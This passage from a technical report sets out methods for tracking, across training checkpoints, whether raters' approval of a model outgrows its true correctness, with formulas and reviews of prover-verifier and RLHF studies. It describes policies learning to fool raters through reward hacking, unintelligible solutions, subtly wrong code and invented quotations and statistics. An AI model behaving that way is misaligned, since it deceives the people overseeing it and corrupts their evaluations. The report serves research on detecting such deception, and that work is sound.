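An answer key also ignores the reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) reports that in one pass through the training data, 8.9% of a policy's responses matched the key despite flawed reasoning, as judged by another model. Kirchner and colleagues told their raters to judge the whole solution but scored them against the final answer alone, so a rater who rejected a right answer because of a bad step would have been marked wrong. The evaluator should either ask raters to judge only the final answer or use gold labels that cover the steps. AI can help produce those labels.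 In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged right answers with wrong reasoning. Human experts agreed with 98% of the cases it flagged, but it missed about 17% of the cases they found.

### What a 5% label error does

Suppose that gold labels are wrong for 5% of outputs, at random. If $c$ is true correctness and $e$ the error rate, measured correctness is

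$$c' = (1-e)\,c + e\,(1-c).$$

At $e = 0.05$ this equals $0.05 + 0.9c$, so a true gain of 20 points appears only slightly smaller, at 18.

The apparent false-positive rate suffers much more. The outputs marked incorrect now include some correct ones, which raters usually approve. With a true false-positive rate of $f$ and a true-positive rate of $t$, the apparent false-positive rate is

$$f' = \frac{(1-c)(1-e)\,f + c\,e\,t}{(1-c)(1-e) + c\,e}.$$

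Take raters who approve 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones throughout, as in Run A.

| True correctness | Measured correctness | True false-positive rate | Apparent false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 33% |
| 70% | 68% | 30% | 37% |
| 90% | 86% | 30% | 49% |

The raters are the same in every row, and the policy only gets better. As truly wrong outputs become rarer, correct outputs mislabeled as wrong make up a growing share of those marked wrong. An evaluator who trusted the last column would therefore mistakenly conclude that the policy had learned to mislead people.

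Label errors that run in only one direction have different effects. If the only errors are right answers marked wrong, as is typical of answer keys, the apparent false-positive rate rises almost as much as in the table. If the only errors are wrong answers marked right, as is typical of weak unit tests, measured correctness is too high, but every output marked wrong is wrong. The apparent false-positive rate may still be too low, because programs with bugs subtle enough to pass the tests are probably also the most likely to fool raters.

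Label error can also change during a run. *TinyV* (2025) followed two models during reinforcement learning and counted the training prompts on which an answer checker rejected at least one correct response. The share of such prompts rose steadily after the first pass through the data and ended at 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for the other, probably because the models tried more varied answer formats. (The share of all responses wrongly rejected would be much lower.) AI judges without an answer key may be worse. Gupta and Joshi describe one that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Replacing gold labels with such a judge could make measured correctness rise even if the policy never improved.

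The best check is to have an expert re-examine outputs that raters approved but whose gold label is "incorrect". In the last row of the table, 59% of these outputs are actually correct. The expert should also recheck a random sample of the other outputs, because correcting labels only in the first group would make the raters look better than they are. Both samples should include outputs from early and late checkpoints.

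### Raters

For the story questions, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Each judged ten practice arguments, and the researchers dropped ten people with low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever argument the model produced. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students after removing careless ones and some who appeared to be submitting ChatGPT's answers. The programming raters could write and run tests, but the interface disabled copying to make it harder to paste the code into a chatbot.

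Screening of this kind removes the most gullible raters, so those who remain are more skeptical than the public. That is acceptable for tracking change if the group stays the same across checkpoints. Screening on separate practice items is safer than screening on the test itself, because if a late checkpoint misled some raters so well that they scored no better than chance, dropping them for low accuracy would hide part of the effect.

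Pay affects verdicts too. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a story question and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programming raters also stated their confidence, earning $9 if they were fully confident and right, $1 if fully confident and wrong, and $2 if unsure. A rater with no idea whether a program worked could expect an average of $5 for claiming full confidence, compared with $2 for answering "unsure". The researchers meant to discourage "unsure", and they caution against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. Because an "unsure" verdict does not count as approval, changing the pay partway through the evaluation could shift the approval curve.

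Kirchner and colleagues paid raters for completed work and did not tell them whether they had judged correctly. Withholding feedback slows the raters' learning, which is useful when the same people judge several checkpoints. But flat pay gives raters little reason to use the whole 45 seconds.

The evaluator must also decide how closely raters should resemble the people whose judgments trained the reward model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) call it "perilous" to use the same workforce to train and evaluate a model, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process. Their summarizers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred these summaries even to human-written ones, perhaps partly because some labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

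That weakness can be useful for tracking checkpoints. A policy is most likely to have learned to fool raters like those who labeled the reward data, so these raters should give the earliest sign of trouble. Raters like the system's eventual users show whether the trouble will matter in practice. An evaluator who can afford both groups learns more by comparing them. If approval rises without correctness only in the first group, the policy has probably learned that group's habits and not a general ability to persuade.

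The wording of the question and the layout of the page should stay fixed, whoever the raters are. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people chose between texts, and the experimenter later secretly swapped their choices. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Preferences are probably easier to shift than judgments of correctness, but the result suggests that small changes in presentation can alter raters' verdicts without their knowledge.

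### Checkpoints and prompts

The simplest plan is to test at equal intervals of training steps. *Autorubric* (2026) used an AI judge to score a policy on 81 held-out prompts every five steps. The mean score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45.

Spacing checkpoints evenly can waste ratings when most of the change comes early. In *Heimdall* (2025), a model learning to verify solutions to competition mathematics improved quickly at first, then slowly approached 94.5% accuracy. An evaluator might reasonably put half of the checkpoints in the first fifth of such a run. But reward hacking often begins late. Among the cases that Gupta and Joshi review, one policy's training reward and true reward diverged at about step 250 and another's at about step 450. In a third experiment, five of ten repeated runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge wrongly rewarded, and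 those policies had converged on this behavior within about 170 steps. A plan that samples densely at the start therefore still needs regular tests until the end of the run.

Checkpoints can be spaced by KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. This helps when comparing repeated runs, because Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same KL penalty and different random seeds can end at quite different divergences. The square root of divergence is a better scale than divergence itself. If divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, four equal intervals of divergence in a 400-step run would end at steps 200, 283, 346 and 400, with no checkpoint in the first half of the run before step 200. Equal intervals of the square root would end at steps 100, 200, 300 and 400. With a penalty, divergence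 levels off, so either scale would place few checkpoints late in the run.

Spacing checkpoints by training reward puts more of them where reward climbs fastest, and a newly discovered exploit may show up there. This method fails if the policy switches from doing the task to using an exploit that earns the same reward. The reward scale also changes whenever developers replace the reward model.

Combining several rules for choosing checkpoints works better than using any one alone. The training program can save checkpoints often, and where gold labels are automatic, the evaluator can measure correctness on all of them. Raters then judge a small, evenly spaced set that includes the starting model and the last checkpoint. The evaluator adds checkpoints wherever reward, correctness, divergence or output length changes sharply. The batch with these added checkpoints should also include some outputs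 from checkpoints already judged, shown to new raters. Otherwise, a difference between batches could come from the raters.

Every checkpoint should answer the same prompts under the same generation settings, and the prompts should not appear in the training data for the policy or the reward model. The limit on output length needs particular care. One of Kirchner and colleagues' models appeared to lose much of its accuracy at 8,000 steps because its solutions had grown long enough to reach the limit.

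### Mathematics solutions judged in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, came closest to this design with human raters. They asked whether training a model to get right answers makes its solutions harder for people to check, and whether a different kind of training could prevent this.

The researchers started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had some extra training on mathematical text. They then trained one version with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. They took solutions from the starting model and from this version after 3,000 and 7,000 steps.

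Another version, called the prover, learned to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. The verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trained in two roles, set by its instructions. It earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when acting as a helpful prover, and for incorrect solutions that did so when acting as a sneaky prover. The sneaky solutions were added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same tricks stopped working. The researchers took the helpful prover's solutions from the end of each round.

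Seventy-five people judged the solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator, scratch paper or outside help. If time ran out, they had to guess. The researchers removed four people whose accuracy was indistinguishable from chance. They collected 15,983 judgments, a little over 200 per person.

The paper plots raters' accuracy and the time they took but doesn't print the values, so only the direction of the changes is certain. Raters reliably told right from wrong on the starting model's solutions, but were noticeably less accurate and slower on solutions from the version trained only for correctness. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that raters made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. The deterioration was worst on problems the model could not solve reliably. Late in training,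 the model's solutions worked through each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

Raters did better with the checkable version, becoming faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's. But it was less accurate than the version trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the figures at 60% and 80%. OpenAI describes this as half of the possible gain, which implies that the starting model scored about 40%. Kim and Lee propose having a separate model rewrite finished solutions in a checkable form. Their rewriting model kept almost all of the original accuracy, but they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

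Neither version of the experiment is a full checkpoint evaluation. The correctness-only version has just three points, and its reward came from the answer key, so training did not reward a judge's approval. The checkable version has more points, but they do not follow a single policy through training, because each round restarted the prover from the same initial weights and changed only the verifier's training data.

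### Order, blinding and balance

The researchers assigned solutions to raters at random, and each rater saw a mixture from every checkpoint. A strict or tired rater therefore lowered approval at all checkpoints alike. No one worked more than four hours in total, which limited practice and fatigue.

An earlier pilot shows why these precautions matter. Ten people judged solutions with a one-minute limit, working through the rounds in order from round 0 over about a month. By the last round they had weeks of practice and perhaps less patience. The researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the data.

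Two of the researchers' findings rest on this pilot. First, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds, which might mean that the solutions grew subtler or that the raters grew tired. Second, when the prover was trained only to maximize the verifier's score, raters' accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds. But accuracy would also stay flat if practice made raters three points better each round while the solutions became three points harder to judge. This second experiment is therefore one of their least reliable, although it came closest to testing whether ordinary training against a reward model misleads people.

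Wen and colleagues also didn't tell raters which model had written an output, and they had no one judge the same question twice, since a second encounter would be easier. An evaluator with a fixed set of prompts can do the same by rotating the assignments. Suppose there are six checkpoints and 300 prompts. The evaluator divides the prompts into six sets of 50 and the raters into six groups. The first group judges set 1 from checkpoint 1, set 2 from checkpoint 2, and so on. The second group judges set 1 from checkpoint 2, set 2 from checkpoint 3, and so on, returning to checkpoint 1 for set 6. The other groups continue the pattern. Each group then judges every checkpoint without repeating a prompt, and together the groups cover all 300 prompts at every checkpoint. Each rater should see the outputs in a random order. Blinding will never be perfect, because late outputs often have a recognizable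 style, but raters who don't know the training history have less reason to treat that style as a sign of progress.

Kirchner and colleagues' sampling was less suitable for measuring approval. For each problem, they took up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each prover and gave every rater a balanced mixture. Balancing the mixture does use raters' time well, since a natural sample from a good model contains few wrong solutions. It also keeps raters' accuracy from rising just because the model gives more right answers.

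However, accuracy on a balanced sample combines two kinds of error: approving incorrect solutions and rejecting correct ones. Raters who approve 90% of correct solutions and 50% of incorrect ones are 70% accurate on a balanced sample, and so are raters who approve 50% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. But if the model is right 80% of the time, the first group will approve 82% of its natural output and the second only 42%. Since Kirchner and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for each checkpoint, we can't tell from their results which kind of error increased. The unintelligible late solutions suggest that at least some of the errors were rejections of correct solutions.

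An evaluator can recover the natural approval rate from a balanced sample by recording approval rates for correct and incorrect answers separately, then weighting them by how often the checkpoint is actually right or wrong. Wen and colleagues similarly reweighted their raters' verdicts to match the full set of questions. Their sample had 200 questions that the models before and after training both got right or both got wrong, balanced between the two cases, and 50 that only one of the models got right.

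Reweighting cannot account for the problems that Kirchner and colleagues excluded because they produced only correct or only incorrect solutions, since there are no verdicts on them. Raters may also become more suspicious when half of the solutions they see are wrong, which would change the approval rates themselves. Having different people judge a smaller sample with the natural proportion of wrong solutions would show how large this effect is.

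### Recent work

No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have collected both human verdicts and gold labels at many checkpoints of one training run. Wang and colleagues call dense human feedback throughout reinforcement learning infeasible. To check their AI judge, two of them scored outputs from 24 evaluation steps spread over several runs. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports using the judge as a reference, but it doesn't show how human scores changed over the course of any run.

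*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) sampled outputs from every checkpoint of a run, and two of the researchers judged 200 of them. They judged which response was better, not whether it was correct, and pooled the results into a single win rate. With only 200 examples, separate rates for each checkpoint would have been very noisy.

Other studies compare approval with more direct measures of truthfulness or usefulness, but only for finished models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after training on human feedback, a model received more top ratings from evaluators and made more misleading statements. In *RLHS* (2025), people used an AI shopping assistant and rated their satisfaction before and after learning whether the product met their needs. The study also measured how well their purchases served them. The same tests would work on a series of checkpoints.

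In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues sent labelers a steady stream of outputs from the current policy and the starting model throughout training, and used the choices to estimate how often labelers preferred the current policy's outputs. They had no gold labels because their tasks had no single right answer. An evaluator could add tasks with known answers to such a stream to get a correctness curve, but would still need to mix in outputs from earlier checkpoints to separate changes in the policy from changes in the labelers.

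## Calculating approval, correctness and rater error at each checkpoint

After raters judge a checkpoint's outputs and the evaluator compares those outputs with the gold labels, each output falls into one of four cells. Here are invented counts for 200 outputs from a starting model.

| | Raters approve | Raters reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by gold label | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Incorrect by gold label | 30 | 70 | 100 |
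| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Correctness is 100 out of 200, or 50%, and approval is 110 out of 200, or 55%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that raters approve, here 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that they approve, here 30%.

### The approval identity

Every approved output is either correct or incorrect. If $C$ is correctness and $A$ is approval, adding the two groups gives

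$$A = C \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1 - C) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}.$$

With the counts above, this is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.55. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of counts. Epidemiologists use it to relate the share of people who test positive for a disease to the share who have it, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. If the evaluator showed raters a balanced sample, $C$ must still be the checkpoint's correctness before balancing.

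Subtracting $C$ from both sides gives the gap between the curves:

$$A - C = (1 - C) \cdot \mathrm{FPR} - C \cdot (1 - \mathrm{TPR}).$$

The gap is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, minus the share that are right but rejected. In the table, that is 15% minus 10%, or 5 percentage points. The raters' overall error rate is the sum of these two shares, 25%.

Because the gap is a difference, it can be zero while raters make many mistakes. This happens when

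$$C = \frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FPR} + (1 - \mathrm{TPR})},$$

which is 60% for these raters. At that point they wrongly approve 12% of outputs and wrongly reject another 12%. Approval and correctness are both exactly 60%, yet almost a quarter of the verdicts are wrong. Raters who approved 60% of outputs at random would also produce a gap of zero, with 48% of their verdicts wrong.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same crossing point for AI judges. In its example, a judge that approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%.

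### Excess approval

It is tempting to assume that approval and correctness will rise in parallel as long as the policy isn't fooling anyone. But if the raters' two rates stay constant, the identity gives

$$\Delta A = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}) \cdot \Delta C.$$

When the policy corrects a wrong output, the chance that raters approve it rises from 30% to 80%, so each corrected output adds half an approval on average. If correctness rises from 50% to 60%, approval rises from 55% to 60% and equals correctness. If correctness reaches 90%, approval will be 75%, which is 15 points below correctness.

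The gap between approval and correctness can also widen when raters judge exactly as before. If correctness falls from 50% to 30%, approval falls only from 55% to 45%, and the gap grows from 5 points to 15. Parallel curves can hide a problem. If correctness and approval both rise by 10 points, to 60% and 65%, the starting rates account for only 60% approval, and something else must explain the remaining 5 points.

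A better baseline is the approval that a checkpoint would get if raters still had their starting rates. Excess approval at checkpoint $t$ is the difference between actual approval and that baseline:

$$E_t = A_t - \big[\,C_t \cdot \mathrm{TPR}_0 + (1 - C_t) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}_0\,\big].$$

This report introduces the measure, so no published values exist for comparison. The table shows its value at two possible later checkpoints.

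| | Start | Honest improvement | More convincing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| True-positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Approval | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Approval at starting rates | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Excess approval | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

Replacing $A_t$ with the approval identity splits the excess into a part from correct outputs and a part from incorrect ones:

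$$E_t = C_t\,(\mathrm{TPR}_t - \mathrm{TPR}_0) + (1 - C_t)\,(\mathrm{FPR}_t - \mathrm{FPR}_0).$$

In the last column, correct outputs contribute 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 (2.5 percentage points) and incorrect ones contribute 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 (10 points). The first contribution may be welcome, since the policy may be explaining its correct answers better. The other 10 points are approvals of wrong answers that the starting raters would have rejected.

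An evaluator should report both parts, because they can cancel out. Suppose correctness stays at 50% while the true-positive rate falls to 65% and the false-positive rate rises to 45%. Approval is still 55% and the total excess is zero, although the raters have become much worse at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones.

Runs A, B and C from the first section all start with raters who approve 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. By the last checkpoint, the gap between approval and correctness has shrunk from 10 points to 2 in Run A and grown from 10 to 12 in Run B, but excess approval is zero in both. In Run C, excess approval is 9 points, all from incorrect outputs.

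Errors in the gold labels can create a small excess in an honest run. If raters keep their starting rates and 5% of labels are wrong, as in the previous section's example, the evaluator will measure an excess of about 2 points when true correctness has risen from 50% to 70%, and nearly 5 points when it has reached 90%. Errors in the starting rates also affect the excess, because the calculation uses those rates at every checkpoint. If chance makes the starting false-positive rate look too low, the whole excess curve will be too high, and testing more checkpoints won't correct it. Extra verdicts on the starting model are therefore worth collecting.

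### Why the starting rates cannot replace gold labels

An evaluator who is short of gold labels might measure the raters' two rates once and then solve the identity for correctness at every later checkpoint:

$$C = \frac{A - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for AI judges. It assumes that a judge's error rates depend only on whether the answer is correct, and reinforcement learning may well break that assumption. For the checkpoint with more convincing errors, the formula gives (0.675 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 75%, when correctness is really 50%. Dividing by 0.50 doubles the 12.5-point excess in approval to a 25-point error. The error is larger when raters are worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and if they approve both equally often, the formula divides by zero.

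Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in which a correction for judge error ranked two real models in the wrong order. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One AI judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers: the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49 points behind. A correction can therefore rank models wrongly even when its confidence interval excludes a tie. The judges were AI models and the answers came from two unrelated models, so the result provides little evidence about how far human error rates drift within a run.

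Fiedler suggests checking whether the difference between the two rates is the same for both models, but warns that a match does not prove that using the same rates for both is safe. For example, if both rates rise by 10 points, their difference doesn't change, but approval rises by 10 points without any gain in correctness.

### Telling leniency from confusion

Raters may approve more wrong outputs because they have become more lenient or because they find it harder to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

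The theory assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of correctness, ranging from weak to strong. Correct outputs make a stronger impression on average than incorrect ones, but the two distributions overlap. The rater approves any output whose impression exceeds a threshold. Lenient raters have a low threshold, while the distributions overlap more for confused raters.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for sensitivity, $d'$, and the criterion, $c$:

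$$d' = z(\mathrm{TPR}) - z(\mathrm{FPR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\mathrm{TPR}) + z(\mathrm{FPR})\big].$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two distributions. The criterion is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means raters lean toward approval.

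At the start, $z(0.80)$ is 0.84 and $z(0.30)$ is −0.52, so sensitivity is 1.37 and the criterion is −0.16. The table compares these values with those for other cases. Its last column converts sensitivity into the chance that a rater shown one correct and one incorrect output would pick the correct one.

| Case | TPR | FPR | Sensitivity | Criterion | Picks the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
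| Start, and honest improvement | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 83% |
| More convincing errors | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.04 | −0.52 | 77% |
| Leniency alone | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.37 | −0.68 | 83% |
| Confusion, almost alone | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.13 | 64% |

At the checkpoint with more convincing errors, raters have become both more lenient and somewhat less able to tell right outputs from wrong ones. If they had only become lenient enough to approve half of the wrong outputs, they would also approve 91% of the right ones, but they approve 85%.

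The distinction affects what an evaluator should do. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because their threshold changes, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had instead become less able to see faults. Similarly, clearer instructions or different pay might correct lenient raters, while confused ones probably need more time or better tools. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* likewise distinguishes between a general readiness to believe health claims and difficulty in telling true ones from false ones.

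The criterion can fall even if the raters haven't changed. If the policy learns to write more confidently whether it is right or wrong, all its outputs make a stronger impression, and more of them exceed the raters' unchanged threshold. The formulas give the same result as if the raters had lowered their threshold. But if the same raters judged shuffled, unlabeled outputs from every checkpoint, a consistent difference in criterion between checkpoints must come from the outputs.

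The formulas also assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide. An evaluator cannot test this with yes-or-no verdicts but can with graded ones, such as the five levels of confidence that Wen and colleagues collected. The evaluator places the approval cutoff between each pair of neighboring levels in turn, which gives four pairs of TPR and FPR, and plots $z(\mathrm{TPR})$ against $z(\mathrm{FPR})$. If the assumptions hold, the points lie near a straight line with a slope of 1. If the slope is clearly different, $d'$ will change with leniency even when the overlap stays the same, and the area under a plot of TPR against FPR is a safer measure.

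$z$ is infinite for rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are likely at late checkpoints with few wrong outputs. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of outputs in each row of the two-by-two table, at every checkpoint. If raters approve none of 12 wrong outputs, the adjusted false-positive rate is 0.5/13, or about 4%.

### The composition problem

The false-positive rate can rise even if the policy never becomes more persuasive. Training probably removes obvious errors sooner than subtle ones, since the policy learns to solve easy problems first and a reward model can penalize only the mistakes it detects. The remaining errors are then harder to spot on average.

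Suppose a starting model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. Half of its errors are obvious, and raters approve 10% of them. The other half are subtle, and raters approve 50% of them, so the overall false-positive rate is 30%. Training then corrects 20 of the obvious errors and 5 of the subtle ones and changes nothing else.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Correctness | False-positive rate | Wrong and approved, share of all outputs |
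|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 | 25 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| After | 5 | 20 | 75% | 42% | 10.5% |

The false-positive rate has risen by 12 points, although every remaining error is as convincing as before. If the true-positive rate stays at 80%, excess approval is 3 points. But anyone who relies on approved outputs is better off, because the share of those outputs that are wrong has fallen from 27% to 15%.

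The last column of the table gives the share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved, which removing errors cannot increase. In the earlier case of more convincing errors, that share rises from 15% to 25%, so the removal of easy errors cannot be the explanation. Either the policy has made new errors or raters find the old ones more convincing. The gold labels show how many errors are new. If 4% of the prompts went from right to wrong, new errors can explain at most 4 of the 10 extra percentage points.

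The mix of correct outputs can also affect the true-positive rate. As the policy starts to solve harder problems, its correct outputs include more solutions that raters struggle to follow. Raters may reject these more often, which would make excess approval too low and could hide an increase in persuasion.

### Comparing like with like

The most direct remedy is to calculate the false-positive rate only on prompts that the policy gets wrong at both checkpoints being compared, as Wen and colleagues did. This excludes from both rates the prompts that the policy learned to answer correctly between the two checkpoints.

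This works less well with many checkpoints. Suppose there are 300 prompts. At any checkpoint, the policy has a 10% chance of getting each of 100 easy prompts wrong, 50% for each of 100 medium ones and 90% for each of 100 hard ones. If the errors are otherwise independent, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Checkpoints compared | Prompts wrong at all of them | Share that are hard |
|---|---|---|
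| 1 | 150 | 60% |
| 2 | 107 | 76% |
| 3 | 86 | 85% |
| 6 | 55 | 97% |
| 10 | 35 | Nearly 100% |

Overall correctness stays at 50% here, and the set would shrink faster if the policy were improving. The remaining prompts are few and almost all hard, so their false-positive rate is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary prompts. Questions with a wrong answer in the key also make up a growing share of the set. If the key is wrong on 15 of the 300 questions and the policy always answers them correctly, its answers will be marked wrong every time. These questions' share of the set would rise from about 10% at one checkpoint to more than 20% after six, and raters would rightly approve many of the answers.

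Comparing each checkpoint only with the starting model avoids most of the shrinkage. But each comparison then uses a different set of prompts, so a larger increase at step 300 than at step 200 might be due to the different prompts.

Difficulty weighting keeps more of the data. The evaluator sorts prompts into groups before training, calculates the false-positive rate within each group at each checkpoint, and averages the rates using fixed weights. If the groups in the composition example matched the obvious and subtle errors perfectly, equal weights would correctly give 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30% both before and after training. But half the weight in the later figure would fall on only five outputs. With a true approval rate of 10%, raters would approve none of the five 59% of the time, and a single approval would give a measured rate of 20%.

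A good measure of difficulty is also hard to find. The starting model's failure rate over many attempts is simple to measure, but people may easily spot the errors in solutions to problems that are hard for the model. Kirchner and colleagues divided solutions into quarters by how often the model solved the problem. They appear to have done this separately for each checkpoint, in which case the hardest quarter contained different problems each time. Tracking change requires each group to contain the same problems at every checkpoint.

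A statistical model can use every verdict. Let $y$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. For an output from checkpoint $t$ on prompt $i$, judged by rater $j$, a suitable model is

$$z\big(P(\text{approve})\big) = a_t + d'_t\, y + u_i + v_j.$$

Here $u_i$ is higher for prompts that attract more approval, and $v_j$ is higher for lenient raters. For a typical prompt and rater, $a_t$ gives the false-positive rate at each checkpoint and $d'_t$ is sensitivity. This model belongs to the family of multilevel generalized linear models, which *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for as an alternative to the traditional calculation for each person. A prompt that the policy gets wrong at steps 100 and 300 but right at step 200 still contributes to the comparison.

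This equation should have separate prompt effects for correct and incorrect outputs instead of a single one, because a hard question probably leads raters to approve more wrong answers and fewer right ones. A multilevel model also pulls its estimates for prompts with few verdicts toward the average, so it will remove only part of the composition effect if the policy gets most prompts wrong at only one checkpoint. It is still the best choice for a curve with many checkpoints, and the prompts that the policy gets wrong at both the start and the end of the run provide a useful check on it.

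All three remedies hold the prompt fixed, but the policy's error on that prompt can still change. This matters little for story questions with two options, because a policy that gets a question wrong twice has chosen the same wrong answer and only its argument can differ. A program, however, can be wrong in a new and subtler way. Wen and colleagues noticed that their raters often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and that the trained model wrote less of it. A program that no longer crashes but still gives wrong answers is harder to judge, though arguably better. To measure how much of a rise in the false-positive rate comes from changes like this, an evaluator would need experts to classify the errors.

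## The experiment that found raters misled after training, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more convincing to people without making it correct more often. Other researchers later examined the code and found that, in the story task, the policy received only the opening of each story and the reward model received no story text. This does not invalidate the raters' verdicts, but the missing text may explain much of the result on that task.

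### Three set-ups, each measured twice

The policies had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. For the stories, the researchers first trained Llama 2 to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they first trained DeepSeek-Coder to imitate 2,148 correct programs. They then trained both with PPO.

On the story task, the task-specific reward model was trained on 8,525 examples and the general one on 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated their raters, who mostly relied on a few simple tests. The rule rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one rater and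 another and 0.49 between the gold labels and the raters.

The raters then judged outputs from before and after training, using 250 questions from each dataset. The 35 raters for the stories had up to 3 minutes per question, and the 10 for programming had up to 10 minutes.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
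| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +18.3 points |
| Wrong but approved, share of all outputs | about +11 points | about +8 points | about +14 points |
| Right but rejected, share of all outputs | about +5 points | about −1 point | about 0 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, and the last two rows assume that it did not change at all. They combine the previous section's formulas for the raters' error rate, $\varepsilon$, and the gap between approval and correctness. With $W$ for the wrong but approved share and $R$ for the right but rejected share,

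$$\Delta W = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta \varepsilon + \Delta A - \Delta C), \qquad \Delta R = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta \varepsilon - \Delta A + \Delta C).$$

If correctness had really risen by one point, the estimate for $W$ would be only half a point lower, so the assumption has little effect on it. In programming, essentially all of the rise in approval comes from wrong programs.

The task-specific result is stranger because raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. If about half of the answers were correct, raters must have approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones. This may be because the researchers kept the most tempting wrong option for each question, and a hurried rater may lean toward it when the arguments for both options sound equally good.

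The false-positive rates avoid the composition problem because they cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. A few gullible raters cannot explain the results either, because error rates rose after training for 71% of raters in the task-specific set-up, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming. The paired tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is the least certain because it rests on 10 people.

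The raters also did not try less hard after the model was trained. On the stories, they used the full three minutes before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

### What persuaded the raters

Raters gave reasons for their verdicts, so the researchers could compare successful and unsuccessful arguments for wrong answers. Both the starting and trained models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more relevant. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model made up quotations with economic figures for Britain and Australia. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The starting model's quotations sometimes made no sense or supported the other answer.

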